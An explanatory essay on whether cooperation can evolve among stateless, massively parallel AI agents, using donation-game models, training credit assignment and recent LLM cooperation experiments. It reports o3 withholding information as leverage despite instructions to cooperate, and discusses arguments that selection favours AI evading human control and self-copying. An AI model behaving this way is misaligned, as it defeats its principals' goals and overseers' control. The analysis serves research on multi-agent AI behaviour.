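# Whether cooperation can evolve among memoryless, massively parallel AI instances

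## Social dilemmas, the evolution of cooperation, and how AI instances run

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everybody else is doing. Cooperation is one of its oldest problems. In this field, to cooperate means to give up some of one's own success so that somebody else benefits. People, ants and even cells help one another a great deal, even though those who take help without giving it should do better. The usual explanations rely on how living things meet: the same partners meet repeatedly, others learn who has helped, and relatives live close together.

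A company can run many thousands of copies of the same large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at once. By default, a copy keeps nothing when its conversation ends. Some copies now work as agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or negotiating instead of only answering questions, and they may be dealing with other AI agents. It is not obvious how many of the usual explanations of cooperation apply under these conditions.

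### The donation game

The donation game is about the simplest setting in which the problem comes up. Two players meet once. Each decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. The mathematical biologist Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, defines his terms with the same two quantities: a cooperator pays c for another individual to receive b, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. From here on, c = 1 and b = 2. The payoffs to one player are then:

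| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c = 1 | −c = −1 |
| Player defects | b = 2 | 0 |

Adding 1 to every entry gives 2, 0, 3 and 1, a familiar set of payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. The addition leaves the gaps between payoffs unchanged, and the players' choice depends only on those gaps.

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 1. If the partner defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 1. Defecting comes out ahead by 1 either way, because the defector keeps the 1 that a cooperator gives up. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the partner does. Both players defecting is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Both cooperating is not an equilibrium, because either player could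 switch and move from 1 to 2. Two players who each choose what is best for themselves therefore get 0 apiece, when they could have had 1 apiece by cooperating. A situation where each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

The argument assumes that the payoffs include everything the player cares about. A player who values the partner's gains as highly as its own counts 2 − 1 = 1 for giving and 0 for not giving, so it will give, but these different payoffs make it a different game. The argument also assumes that the choice affects nothing beyond the giver's loss and the partner's gain. This means there are no later rounds, no onlookers, and no link between the two players' choices. Most of the theory of cooperation is about ways this second assumption fails.

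### What it means for cooperation to evolve

Evolution also favors defection, even if no player reasons that it is the dominant strategy. Suppose that in a large population everyone has a fixed strategy, partners meet at random, and strategies that earn more leave more copies. If x is the share of cooperators, a random partner cooperates with probability x, so a defector earns bx on average and a cooperator earns bx − c. Defectors therefore earn c more than cooperators at every value of x.

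Replicator dynamics, the standard model of this process, has a strategy's share grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. The average here is (b − c)x, so the share of cooperators changes at the rate

dx/dt = x[(bx − c) − (b − c)x] = −cx(1 − x).

This is negative whenever the population is mixed. With c = 1, the share of cooperators falls from 90% to 50% in about 2.2 units of time and to 10% in about 4.4 (how long a unit lasts depends on how quickly strategies are copied). Over the same period, the average payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Cooperators do slightly worse in a finite population, because a cooperator cannot receive its own gift. By Nowak's formulas, in an evenly split population of 100, cooperators average about −0.01 and defectors about 1.01.

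Selection can lower a population's average fitness. Nowak explains that the theorem that average fitness rises applies under constant selection, whereas here the fitness of each type depends on how common the types are. Average fitness would be highest in a population made up only of cooperators, but in any mixed population defectors do better than cooperators, so they are copied more often.

Reproduction in this model can be genetic or cultural, so it includes people imitating a habit as well as inheriting a gene. It is less clear what counts as reproduction for AI models, but the general definition is enough to distinguish three claims. An agent may choose to cooperate after assessing its situation. A developer may design an agent to cooperate, through training or instructions. Cooperation may also evolve, which means that cooperative strategies become more common or persist because agents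 that have them do well enough to be copied.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. If a language model gives in a single-round donation game, that tells us something about what its training or instructions produced, but not whether givers would last in competition with takers. Design doesn't permanently settle whether agents cooperate, either. A developer can ship an agent that always gives, but if customers notice that a rival's agent earns them 2 where theirs earns 1, and switch, the giving agent becomes rarer however well its developer built it.

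### Five mechanisms

Something has to offset the defectors' advantage. Nowak (2013), writing with David Rand in *Human cooperation*, uses the word mechanism for an interaction structure that can cause selection to favour cooperation over defection. Such a structure has two parts, how individuals interact to get their payoffs and how they compete to reproduce. The review from 2006 gives five mechanisms:

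- Kin selection: helping can spread when donor and recipient are genetic relatives, because the recipient may carry the same gene.
- Direct reciprocity: when the same two individuals meet repeatedly, helping now can bring help back later.
- Indirect reciprocity: helping earns a good reputation, and others who know of it are more willing to help in turn.
- Network reciprocity: when individuals deal mainly with their neighbours, cooperators can form clusters in which they help each other.
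- Group selection: groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often than groups of defectors, which can outweigh the defectors' advantage inside each group.

Each mechanism has its own condition on costs and benefits, and the conditions differ enough to need separate treatment. The mechanisms also require different abilities. Direct reciprocity works only if a player's behaviour can depend on what its partner did before. Indirect reciprocity requires more. Nowak points out that people must remember their own dealings, keep track of a changing social network, and have language to pass on gossip. The other three mechanisms require no memory in their basic form. Nowak's network model has "plain cooperators and defectors without any strategic complexity", and the individuals in his group selection model simply help or don't. A lack of memory therefore directly threatens direct and indirect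 reciprocity, two of the five mechanisms. The other three depend on who meets whom, who resembles whom and which groups survive, and an agent without memory may or may not meet those conditions.

The mechanisms also don't require anything like a human mind. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (2023) examines which of the same five might apply to tumours, and under what conditions. Doing the same for AI agents has to start with how the agents run.

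### How one model runs as many instances

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. A developer may train the model further and release a new version, but a conversation with the model does not in itself change the weights. To run the model, a company loads the weights onto its servers. When a request arrives as text, the server uses the weights to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The server adds a token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

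An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context window, the text it can read while it acts. This text is its only working memory. When two people use the same model at the same time, their instances have the same weights but different context windows, and neither instance can read the other's text unless software passes it along. Servers handle many sessions in parallel, so a popular model runs as a great many instances at once, which start with the same dispositions but have different information.

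A chatbot usually knows what its user said a minute ago because the software around the model sends the conversation again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, so the programmer sends the full history with every request. A stateless system keeps nothing from one session to the next unless an outside system supplies it, and here the term applies even between two messages of one conversation. In the guide's example, an opening greeting takes 12 tokens of input. The follow-up takes 30 because it includes the greeting and the reply as well as the new question.

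Anthropic notes that the earlier turns don't have to come from Claude, and that programmers may write the model's side themselves. In a game, somebody could therefore give an instance a history in which its partner cooperated ten times in a row, when no such rounds took place. Whoever assembles the context window controls what the instance has to go on about the past, whereas animals can misremember but normally can't write one another's memories.

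Strict statelessness may be loosening even at this level. Anthropic describes the interface as stateless "by default" in another version of its documentation. A beta feature called message threads lets the company's servers keep the conversation, so that each later request carries only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and the company deletes it within an hour of its last use.

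### Memory within a session, memory across sessions, and identity

People who call AI agents "memoryless" can have any of several things in mind, and the theory of cooperation treats them differently.

The context window gives an AI instance memory within a session. If two instances play twenty rounds of the donation game in one session, and the software shows each of them the results so far, both can respond in round twenty to what happened in round three. They have the memory that reciprocity requires for as long as the session lasts and the record fits in the window.

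Carrying information across sessions requires persistent memory, which means records stored outside the weights and given to later instances. A file with the line "this supplier broke its last agreement" is enough if the software puts it into the right context window at the right time. The later instance reads about the event rather than recalling it, as a new employee reads a predecessor's notes. For a strategy such as "help those who helped last time", reading works as well as recall if the notes are accurate and complete.

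An identity that others can recognise is separate from memory, though discussions often group the two together. A stateless agent that always trades under one account name can build up a good or bad reputation because its partners keep the record. An agent with a perfect log of every deal it ever made may still appear to each new partner as an anonymous stranger. Reciprocity needs both memory and identity, because agent A can repay agent B next week only if A's side has a record and B is recognisably the same agent. Giving every agent an excellent private memory would therefore do little for cooperation if none of them could tell who they were dealing with.

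### How far "memoryless" fits current products

In late 2026, "memoryless" still fairly describes a bare API call to a model, but it has been getting less accurate for more than two years as a description of the products most people use.

ChatGPT got its first memory feature in April 2024, which let users ask the chatbot to remember something for later chats. In June 2026 OpenAI presented an updated version and described the purpose of memory as letting conversations start from shared context instead of from scratch. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the new system replaces a list of separate facts with a written profile under headings such as work and travel, and revises the profile in the background without anyone asking. The success rate for retrieving facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the update. Users can correct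 the profile or turn memory off, but according to OpenAI's help pages, the summary they see may not include everything the system can draw on.

Personal agents go further by attaching the memory to a persistent character. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, on September 29, 2026. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each Dot works from its own cloud computer, learns its owner's preferences from feedback, and carries its context from ChatGPT into workplace tools such as Slack. Voorhees (2026), who tested the product, wrote in *OpenAI’s Dots* that users name their Dot (his is Puck), can have only one, and talk to it in a single continuous thread. He found the thread long and hard to search, and began moving big projects into separate threads for the Dot to manage. On December 2, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced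 that the agents were available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan as well as the Pro and Business plans.

Meta released its rival agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8. Each user gets a separate virtual machine, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). Meta's press release, *Introducing Muse*, describes an agent that learns from conversations and improves over time. None of this requires different weights for each user, because a system can store notes and files and give the relevant ones to each new instance.

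So these agents have memory across sessions, but mostly of their principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf they act. Knowing that its principal likes aisle seats does not help an agent decide whether to trust the other agent in a negotiation. Muse may come closer to what the theory requires. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports, based on internal instructions, that the agent maps its users' contacts, including people who do not use Muse, and shares anonymised insights across Meta's system. Records about third parties can be used to build reputations, but anonymised records are much less useful for this because a reputation has to be tied to someone in particular.

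Recognisable identity is at an earlier stage. A name like Puck means something to the agent's owner, but a stranger's agent can't use it to check whom it has met. The clearest step towards recognisable identity is a type of specialist agent that OpenAI previewed at the Dots launch. Riley writes that an employer sets up such an agent for one defined job, such as procurement, and gives it its own identity and credentials. These credentials could let a supplier's agent know that it was dealing with the same buyer as last month. It is unclear whether they will work between companies, because their first use is to let the employer control what the agent may do.

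Whether memoryless AI agents can evolve cooperation depends on what counts as the agent. An instance lasts for one session, remembers what is in its context window and, on its own, has no name that a later partner could look up. A model, meaning one set of weights, lasts for months or years and acts through a huge number of instances, but it comes with no single record of what they have all done. An account, such as one person's Dot, can keep stored memory and a stable name as its instances change, and perhaps even when the developer replaces the model with a newer one. Two accounts may therefore deal with each other a hundred times even if no two instances ever meet twice. For each of the five mechanisms, we need to ask which conditions are missing, whether the instance, the model or the account lacks them, and whether something outside that unit, such as a stored record, a registry of identities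 or the way a company organises its agents, can supply them.

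## What is selected when AI models are trained, copied and replaced

For cooperation to evolve among AI systems, selection has to act on something that outlasts a single instance. An instance of a language model has no offspring, and when its session ends, the next instance starts from the same weights whether or not the previous one cooperated.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, looks for what is selected among AIs using a general test for natural selection from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The test requires that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. It does not require genes or births. One of Hendrycks's examples is the web browser Chrome, which has no offspring, but it gained users, its developers kept revising it, and its rivals came to imitate it.

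### What varies and what people copy

At least three things about AI systems can change and spread in this way: the weights, the prompts and software around them, and whole models as products.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of selection acting on a model's weights. The training software has the model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the weights to make the behavior in the better attempts more likely. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Training preserves the tendencies that produced the better attempts rather than the attempts themselves. This is close to replicator dynamics, since an action that scores above average becomes more probable, much as a strategy that earns above average becomes more common.

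Prompts and agent software can change much faster than a model's weights. A developer who wants a better sales agent can rewrite one line of its instructions, compare the results and keep the better version. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry describes AI developers running cycles of variation and selection on prompts as well as on full models. In a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, software picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on coding tasks. Agents that do well produce further agents. The process selects for coding skill because people chose coding tasks as the test. A similar loop could select for hard bargaining if people tested agents on negotiations instead.

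In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for risk assessments to check the whole agentic system around a model for signs of evolution. This approach seems right for cooperation too, because testing the model alone would miss a prompt that someone has tuned over many rounds to get as much as possible from the other side.

Users do much of the selecting among whole models. A model that attracts customers runs as more instances, and its developer has reason to reuse its data and training methods in the next version. Developers eventually retire models that lose customers.

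These processes can favour different behaviour. A developer may train a model to be considerate, a customer may prompt it to give nothing away, and the market may then reward that customer.

### One step of selection

Suppose that 1,000 businesses each use one of two agents, a giver and a taker, and that the agents meet at random and play the donation game. Half the businesses start with the giver. A giver always pays 1 and receives 2 half the time, so it earns 0 on average, while a taker earns 1. Each business also makes 10 from its other activities. If businesses copy one another in proportion to total earnings, the givers' share in the next month is their old share times their earnings, divided by the average earnings:

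0.5 × 10 / 10.5 = 0.476.

About 476 businesses now use the giver, and a month later about 452 do. The income from other activities affects only how fast the givers' share falls. If that income were 1 instead of 10, their share would fall to a third in the first month.

The decline depends on each business choosing which agent to copy by what the agent earned for that business, ignoring its effect on the others. If one company owned all 1,000 businesses and chose a single agent to maximise their combined profit, it would choose the giver, because each agent earns 1 in a population of givers and 0 in a population of takers. The payoffs in the game are the same in both cases, but selection favours a different agent because copying follows combined rather than separate earnings.

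### Who gets the credit for helping

Developers face the same choice when they decide how to score a model during training. One common method, group relative policy optimization, has the same model make several separate attempts and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then updates the weights to make the behaviour in above-average attempts more likely and the behaviour in below-average attempts less likely.

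Four samples run in parallel, and each would receive a reward of 1. If one gives up its reward so that another receives 2 more, the total rises from 4 to 5 and the average from 1 to 1.25.

| Sample | Reward without help | Reward with help | Score against the average of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 1 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Recipient | 1 | 3 | +1.75 |
| Each of the other two | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |

The update makes helping less likely, even though the group did better. It also reinforces whatever the recipient was doing, even if that had nothing to do with the gift.

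In a group of n samples, helping lowers the helper's score by c + (b − c)/n. The first term is the reward the helper gives up. The second arises because the helper is scored against the group average, which rises when b is greater than c. Helping therefore lowers the helper's score even when c is zero. If the rewards in that case were 1, 3, 1 and 1, the average would be 1.5, and the helper, with a reward of 1, would score −0.5.

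Training selects against helping, even though the samples share weights and the same model loses 1 and gains 2, because the update credits each sample's actions only with that sample's own score.

A shared team reward reverses the result. Suppose two teams of four attempt the task, only one team contains a helper, and every member receives its team's total. The totals are 5 and 4, so relative to the average of 4.5, each member of the helper's team scores +0.5 and each member of the other team scores −0.5. Training then makes helping more likely. It also reinforces everything else the helper's teammates did, but those effects should average out over many teams, while helping keeps raising the total. The comparison must include other teams, because within a single team every reward would equal the average and the weights would not change. Crediting each sample with the difference its own action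 made to the total is more precise, and gives the helper +1 and the others 0.

These conclusions are derived from the scoring rules, not observed in a training run, and they apply only when one sample can affect another's reward. In ordinary training, samples usually work separately on the same problem and cannot help each other. But a developer who trains several agents on a shared task has to choose how to assign credit, and scoring each agent individually against the others would teach them not to help.

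### Competition between groups

Group selection, the last of Nowak's five mechanisms, resembles a team reward that nobody designed. His model divides a population into m groups of at most n members. Members deal only with their own group, and those who earn more have more offspring, who join the same group. When a group outgrows its maximum size it may split in two, and another group then dies out. If payoffs affect reproduction only weakly and groups rarely split, selection favours cooperation when

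b/c > 1 + n/m.

In the running example b/c is 2, so cooperation requires more groups than members per group. The threshold for b/c is 1.1 with a hundred groups of ten, but 11 with ten groups of a hundred, far above the example's 2. Biologists still argue about how often group selection matters in nature, and most who study behaviour remain unconvinced.

In the formula, n counts the members of a group whose strategies can differ and spread separately. If a company runs 1,000 instances on the same weights and prompt, takers can't gradually replace givers among them, because the company changes the whole fleet or none of it. The fleet is therefore closer to one individual than to a thousand. This distinction matters for the AI industry, where a few developers each run an enormous number of instances. If every instance counted separately, five companies with 1,000 instances apiece would need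 b/c above 201. With each fleet acting as one individual, competition between fleets would favour any help inside a fleet that gives the recipient more than the helper loses.

This changes if a company lets the agents in its fleet compete. Suppose its software ranks agents with different prompts by individual results, gives the best ones more work and drops the rest. An agent that spends its time helping others would fall in the ranking, as the helper did in the training example. Animal breeders have run into the same problem. When William Muir compared ways of breeding hens for egg production, six generations of selecting individual birds had produced a strain so aggressive that many hens died in attacks.

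Nowak's basic model also has no movement between groups, but companies copy prompts and methods from one another. This copying reduces the differences between groups that group selection needs. Even where the model fits, it favours help within a group and gives no reason to expect one company's agents to be generous to another's.

Researchers have tried a related idea on language models. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested a theory about human cooperation, according to which repeated dealings and rivalry between groups work much better together than either does alone. They ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with three small open models. Six agents, all running the same model, played under one of three conditions. With repeated play only, each agent met every other agent and aimed for the highest personal score. With group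 competition only, the agents formed two teams of three, met only members of the other team, and aimed for the highest team score. The combined condition kept the teams but had everyone meet everyone, and the prompt asked for both a high personal score and a high team score. Tonini and Galke repeated each condition five times per model. The average shares of cooperative choices were:

| Model | Repeated play | Group competition | Both |
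|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi4 reasoning | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito 14b | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined condition. Most of the increase came from matches between teammates, which did not occur under group competition alone, so part of the effect comes from which agents were paired. First moves are more informative, because the prompt hid the opponent's identity and team in the first round. Phi4 opened with cooperation 43% of the time in the combined condition and 29% in each of the others, and Qwen3 rose from 26–27% to 39%, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Cogito again cooperated most under group competition alone. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of play, and Tonini and Galke suspect it did not understand the game well.

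No selection took place in this experiment. The weights stayed fixed, nobody copied the winning agents, and the instruction to care about the team came from the prompt. The results therefore show only how three models respond to a description of group rivalry. Testing whether competition between groups would make cooperative agents more common would require an experiment in which the losing teams disappear.

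### Dispositions that need no memory

An agent can cooperate without memory, although it needs memory to treat a partner according to their past behaviour. If training has made a model inclined to help, that inclination is stored in the weights, so every instance has it from the start. But a stateless instance cannot recognise a partner who previously took its help and gave nothing back. The inclination to help may not last if such partners exploit it and people copy the agents that earn most.

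These dispositions vary widely between models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, making 826,990 decisions in total. The prompts labelled the options with neutral letters and stated the number of rounds. The models did similarly well in games about coordination and strategic reasoning. In the cooperation games, mostly versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of contributions to a common pot, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did.

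The two extremes are not quite comparable because the models faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another and fixed strategies such as "always defect", with five trials for each pairing. The nine frontier models, the most capable in the study, played only the fixed strategies, once each. A model that repays cooperation and punishes defection will cooperate at a different overall rate against different opponents. But the opponents can't account for most of the gap, because the models also responded very differently to cooperation. Affonso found that after an opponent cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%. After an opponent defected, the rates were 4.5% and 1.0%.

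The models' behavior in the opening round is the closest to that of a memoryless agent, because they have no history to read. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99–100% of opening rounds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 86.9%, and GPT-5 Nano in less than 2.7%. In later rounds the prompt listed all the earlier moves, so the models had memory within the session.

Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so a player who cooperates only for the sake of later rounds should stop there. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, while the two Claude Opus models still cooperated about 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but allows that they may just not reason this way about the end of the game. Either explanation would let them cooperate in a single meeting with a stranger,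 which Gemini 3 Pro's approach would not.

A disposition stored in a model's weights may not survive the model's replacement. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and it rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgraded its purchasing agent could unintentionally get one that bargains very differently. Affonso attributes the differences to how each developer trains its models, though the data can't show which part of training is responsible. The data also contain no evidence that customers chose models for how cooperative they were. The changes may well be a side effect of selection for something else.

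Some models fail to help even when they lose nothing by helping. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten agents running the same model together for 20 rounds. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request and send any number of pieces without penalty, and a sender kept its own copy. The agents' instructions were to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. In donation-game terms, c was 0 and b was large. A simple program that always requested missing pieces, answered requests and submitted finished tasks completed about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, OpenAI's o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%.

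A low score could mean that agents withheld information or that they were bad at the task. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the task. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. This is consistent with o3's written reasoning, where about 39% of the passages mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote nothing like this and reached more than 90% when they only had to answer. The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It scored 17% when software made the requests, well below the 50% it reached when it made its own, so the automation probably changed its behaviour and didn't only reveal an unwillingness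 to share.

Yadav and colleagues then gave agents a bonus for each piece they shared, worth a tenth of a completed task. The output of o3 almost tripled, from about 34 tasks to about 100. Of the evidence here, this bears most closely on the point about credit, since a small reward to the helper changed how much help there was. But the bonus was part of the task description and wasn't used to train the model. The experiment also doesn't show how o3 came to behave this way, so the scoring rule that penalises even free help is only a possible explanation.

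Each of these agents could read its own past actions and thoughts, so they did not lack memory. In another variant, the researchers hid public messages, the scoreboard of everyone's revenue and the agents' earlier private thoughts. Seven of the eight models then completed more tasks, and only Claude Sonnet 4 got worse. Because the variant removed all three at once, the improvement may have come from losing the scoreboard rather than the memory.

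### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks argues that competition will push AI agents towards selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. Companies and armies will adopt whichever agents get the best results. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse. People will also hand over more decisions as agents prove useful, and developers will increasingly use AI to build AI, so humans will have less say over the next generation. One careful developer cannot stop this, because others will build less scrupulous agents that outcompete its own.

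Hendrycks is concerned with harm to humans, and argues that reciprocity, kin selection and group selection are unlikely to protect them and may backfire. Reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer in return, and agents have far more in common with one another than with humans. He finds more promise in incentives, consciences (norms that the agents internalise) and institutions through which cooperators band together against defectors. Despite what his paper's title might suggest, he is fairly optimistic that AI agents will cooperate with one another, and thinks it "reasonable to expect that reciprocity could emerge within a community of AIs".

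The economist Tyler Cowen replied in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that a claim this strong needs a formal model, not a series of verbal arguments. The donation game partly supports him, because the same payoffs favour givers or takers depending on whose earnings determine what is copied, and words like "competition" don't specify whose earnings those are.

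*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, makes the most developed objection. They accept that AI development passes Lewontin's test but think the test sets a very low bar. Evolution in the wild mostly proceeds by small random changes that parents pass to offspring, whereas AI developers make large changes on purpose, borrow ideas from competitors, and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication. Dogs and cattle also competed to survive, but people set the terms and often preferred docile animals. Boudry and Friederich would share Hendrycks's worry if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

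Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* but find it less reassuring. They separate "breeder" scenarios, where humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They object to the comparison with domestication because farmers bred animals for traits such as fur and milk, which don't make an animal harder to control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence. Once a model's weights are public, they add, many people can copy and modify it, and some will select for engagement or for getting around filters. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that chess programs became far better than any human without becoming harder to control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels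 and Szathmáry respond that breeders can test only how a system behaves, so they may miss rare and catastrophic failures, and that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to.

Boudry's argument seems stronger today, since people still decide which models and agents to keep. But a domesticated agent that obeys its owner won't necessarily cooperate with other agents. A guard dog is domesticated but unfriendly to strangers. A purchasing agent can likewise be honest with its owner, follow every instruction, and still take all it can from suppliers' agents. If buyers choose agents by how much they save, they will select for this behavior even though the agents remain domesticated. A buyer has reason to consider a supplier's losses only if they also affect the buyer, for example because it has to deal with the same supplier again next month.

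## Repeated interaction and the memory it requires

Direct reciprocity relies on future dealings with the same partner, such as those between a buyer and its supplier. The review *Game theory in biology* singles out two influential articles on the idea, one by Trivers in 1971 and one by Axelrod and Hamilton in 1981. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* recounts that tit-for-tat won a computer tournament for which Axelrod had invited experts to submit strategies.

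### The threshold for tit-for-tat

The most basic model of reciprocity, according to *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, has the same two players repeat the donation game. Let w be the probability that another round follows the current one. The players then meet for 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so w = 0.8 gives five rounds. Two tit-for-tat players help each other every time. A player who always defects gets b from a tit-for-tat partner once and nothing afterwards. With c = 1, b = 2 and w = 0.8, one player's total payoff is:

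| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays tit-for-tat | (b − c)/(1 − w) = 5 | −c = −1 |
| Player always defects | b = 2 | 0 |

*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the same table for two-choice games in general. If nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat, a defector does worse than the others when (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

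w > c/b.

In the running example w must exceed 1/2, which means more than two rounds on average.

The same condition ensures that no other strategy, not just the one compared above, can do better against tit-for-tat. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a player's move affects only the partner's next move. A player who cooperates gives up c now and gains b in the next round, if there is one, so the expected gain is wb − c. When that is positive, the best reply is to cooperate in every round. Two tit-for-tat players do exactly this, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

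The condition does not explain how cooperation gets started. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 to each partner and gets nothing back. With the payoffs in the table, tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection only once it makes up over a quarter of the population. In general, its share must exceed c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)), which is about 1% when w is 0.99. This threshold may be easier for AI agents to reach than for animals. A mutation starts with one animal, while a developer whose model already runs a quarter of the agents in a market could pass the threshold with one update.

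Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the partner retaliates, the first player retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating defections. Each then averages 0.5 per round instead of 1. A strategy that sometimes cooperates after a defection can end the cycle, but it risks giving more to partners who defect deliberately.

### What an agent needs in order to reciprocate

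Trivers's conditions for direct reciprocity included a high chance of meeting again and trust, because a partner may take help and give nothing back. To reciprocate, an AI agent needs memory and a partner it can recognise, and whoever chooses its policy must care about its future.

Tit-for-tat requires remembering only whether each partner cooperated last time. An account can keep that record between sessions, which makes it a better candidate for reciprocity than a memoryless instance.

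Imperfect memory has the same effect as a shorter game. Suppose the record of the last meeting reaches the next instance with probability m, and an instance without a record treats the partner as new and cooperates. Helping now raises the chance of getting help next time by only m, so the condition becomes wm > c/b. With w = 0.8, the record must arrive more than 62.5% of the time. OpenAI's reported retrieval rates for ChatGPT's memory rose from below that threshold to above it between 2024 and 2026, but they measure how well the system finds facts about its user and are weak evidence of how well it would track trading partners.

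The lack of a future is a less obvious problem. An instance whose session ends today gains nothing from next month's deals, but it usually doesn't choose its own policy. A developer trains it and a principal instructs it, and a principal who buys from the same supplier every month can still benefit from later deals. Whether the policy takes those deals into account depends on how the developer and principal choose it. If a developer tests prompts on single negotiations and keeps the one that earns most, the developer is selecting for a game in which w is zero, even if the accounts that later use the prompt deal with each other for years.

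### When neither side remembers

Repeating the game does not help cooperation if neither player's choices can depend on what the other has done. Each player may still follow a schedule, such as cooperating in odd rounds, or choose at random. But if player A ever cooperates, A could defect each time instead. Player B cannot react, so B would give exactly as often as before, and A would receive the same amount while saving c each time it would have given. The same holds for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

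The argument does not depend on w. A thousand rounds between players who can't react to each other's earlier moves are equivalent to a thousand separate single games, in which selection favours defection as before.

The proof assumes that partners meet at random and choose independently. Copies of one model may not choose independently, since they share weights and may tend to choose alike.

### When only one side remembers

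AI agents will often have interactions that only one side remembers. A stateless shopping agent, for example, may deal with a company that keeps a record of every customer.

Suppose the stateless agent follows a fixed policy and the company plays tit-for-tat. The agent earns b − c in every round if it always cooperates, but earns b only once if it always defects. Cooperating therefore earns more when w > c/b, just as it would if the agent had its own memory. The company's records are enough to give the designer a reason to build a cooperative agent.

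But the company has no reason to keep its side of this arrangement. The agent will give no matter what the company does, so the company gains nothing by giving up 1 each time it cooperates. Once the company sees this, it will defect and earn 2 per round instead of 1, while the agent loses 1 per round.

The company loses little by testing whether the agent's policy is fixed. Suppose w = 0.8, and the company defects once, cooperates in the next round, and looks at how the agent responds. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, the company gains 1 from defecting and loses 2 with probability 0.8 in the next round, for an expected net loss of 0.6. If the agent's policy is fixed, the company gains 1 from the test and can defect freely from the round after next, for an expected gain of 4.2. The test is worth making if the chance of a fixed policy is above one in eight. The loss may be even smaller with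 AI agents, because anybody with access to the same model and prompt can run the test in private, and the result applies to every instance.

Always cooperating can still succeed if enough partners reciprocate. If a share p of partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, always cooperating beats always defecting when pw > c/b. At w = 0.8, this requires 62.5% of partners to reciprocate. An agent that plays tit-for-tat needs only 25%, because each defector can exploit it only once. An agent therefore has a reason to cooperate when its partners have memory, and its own memory mainly protects it from exploitation.

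### Longer records and less cooperation

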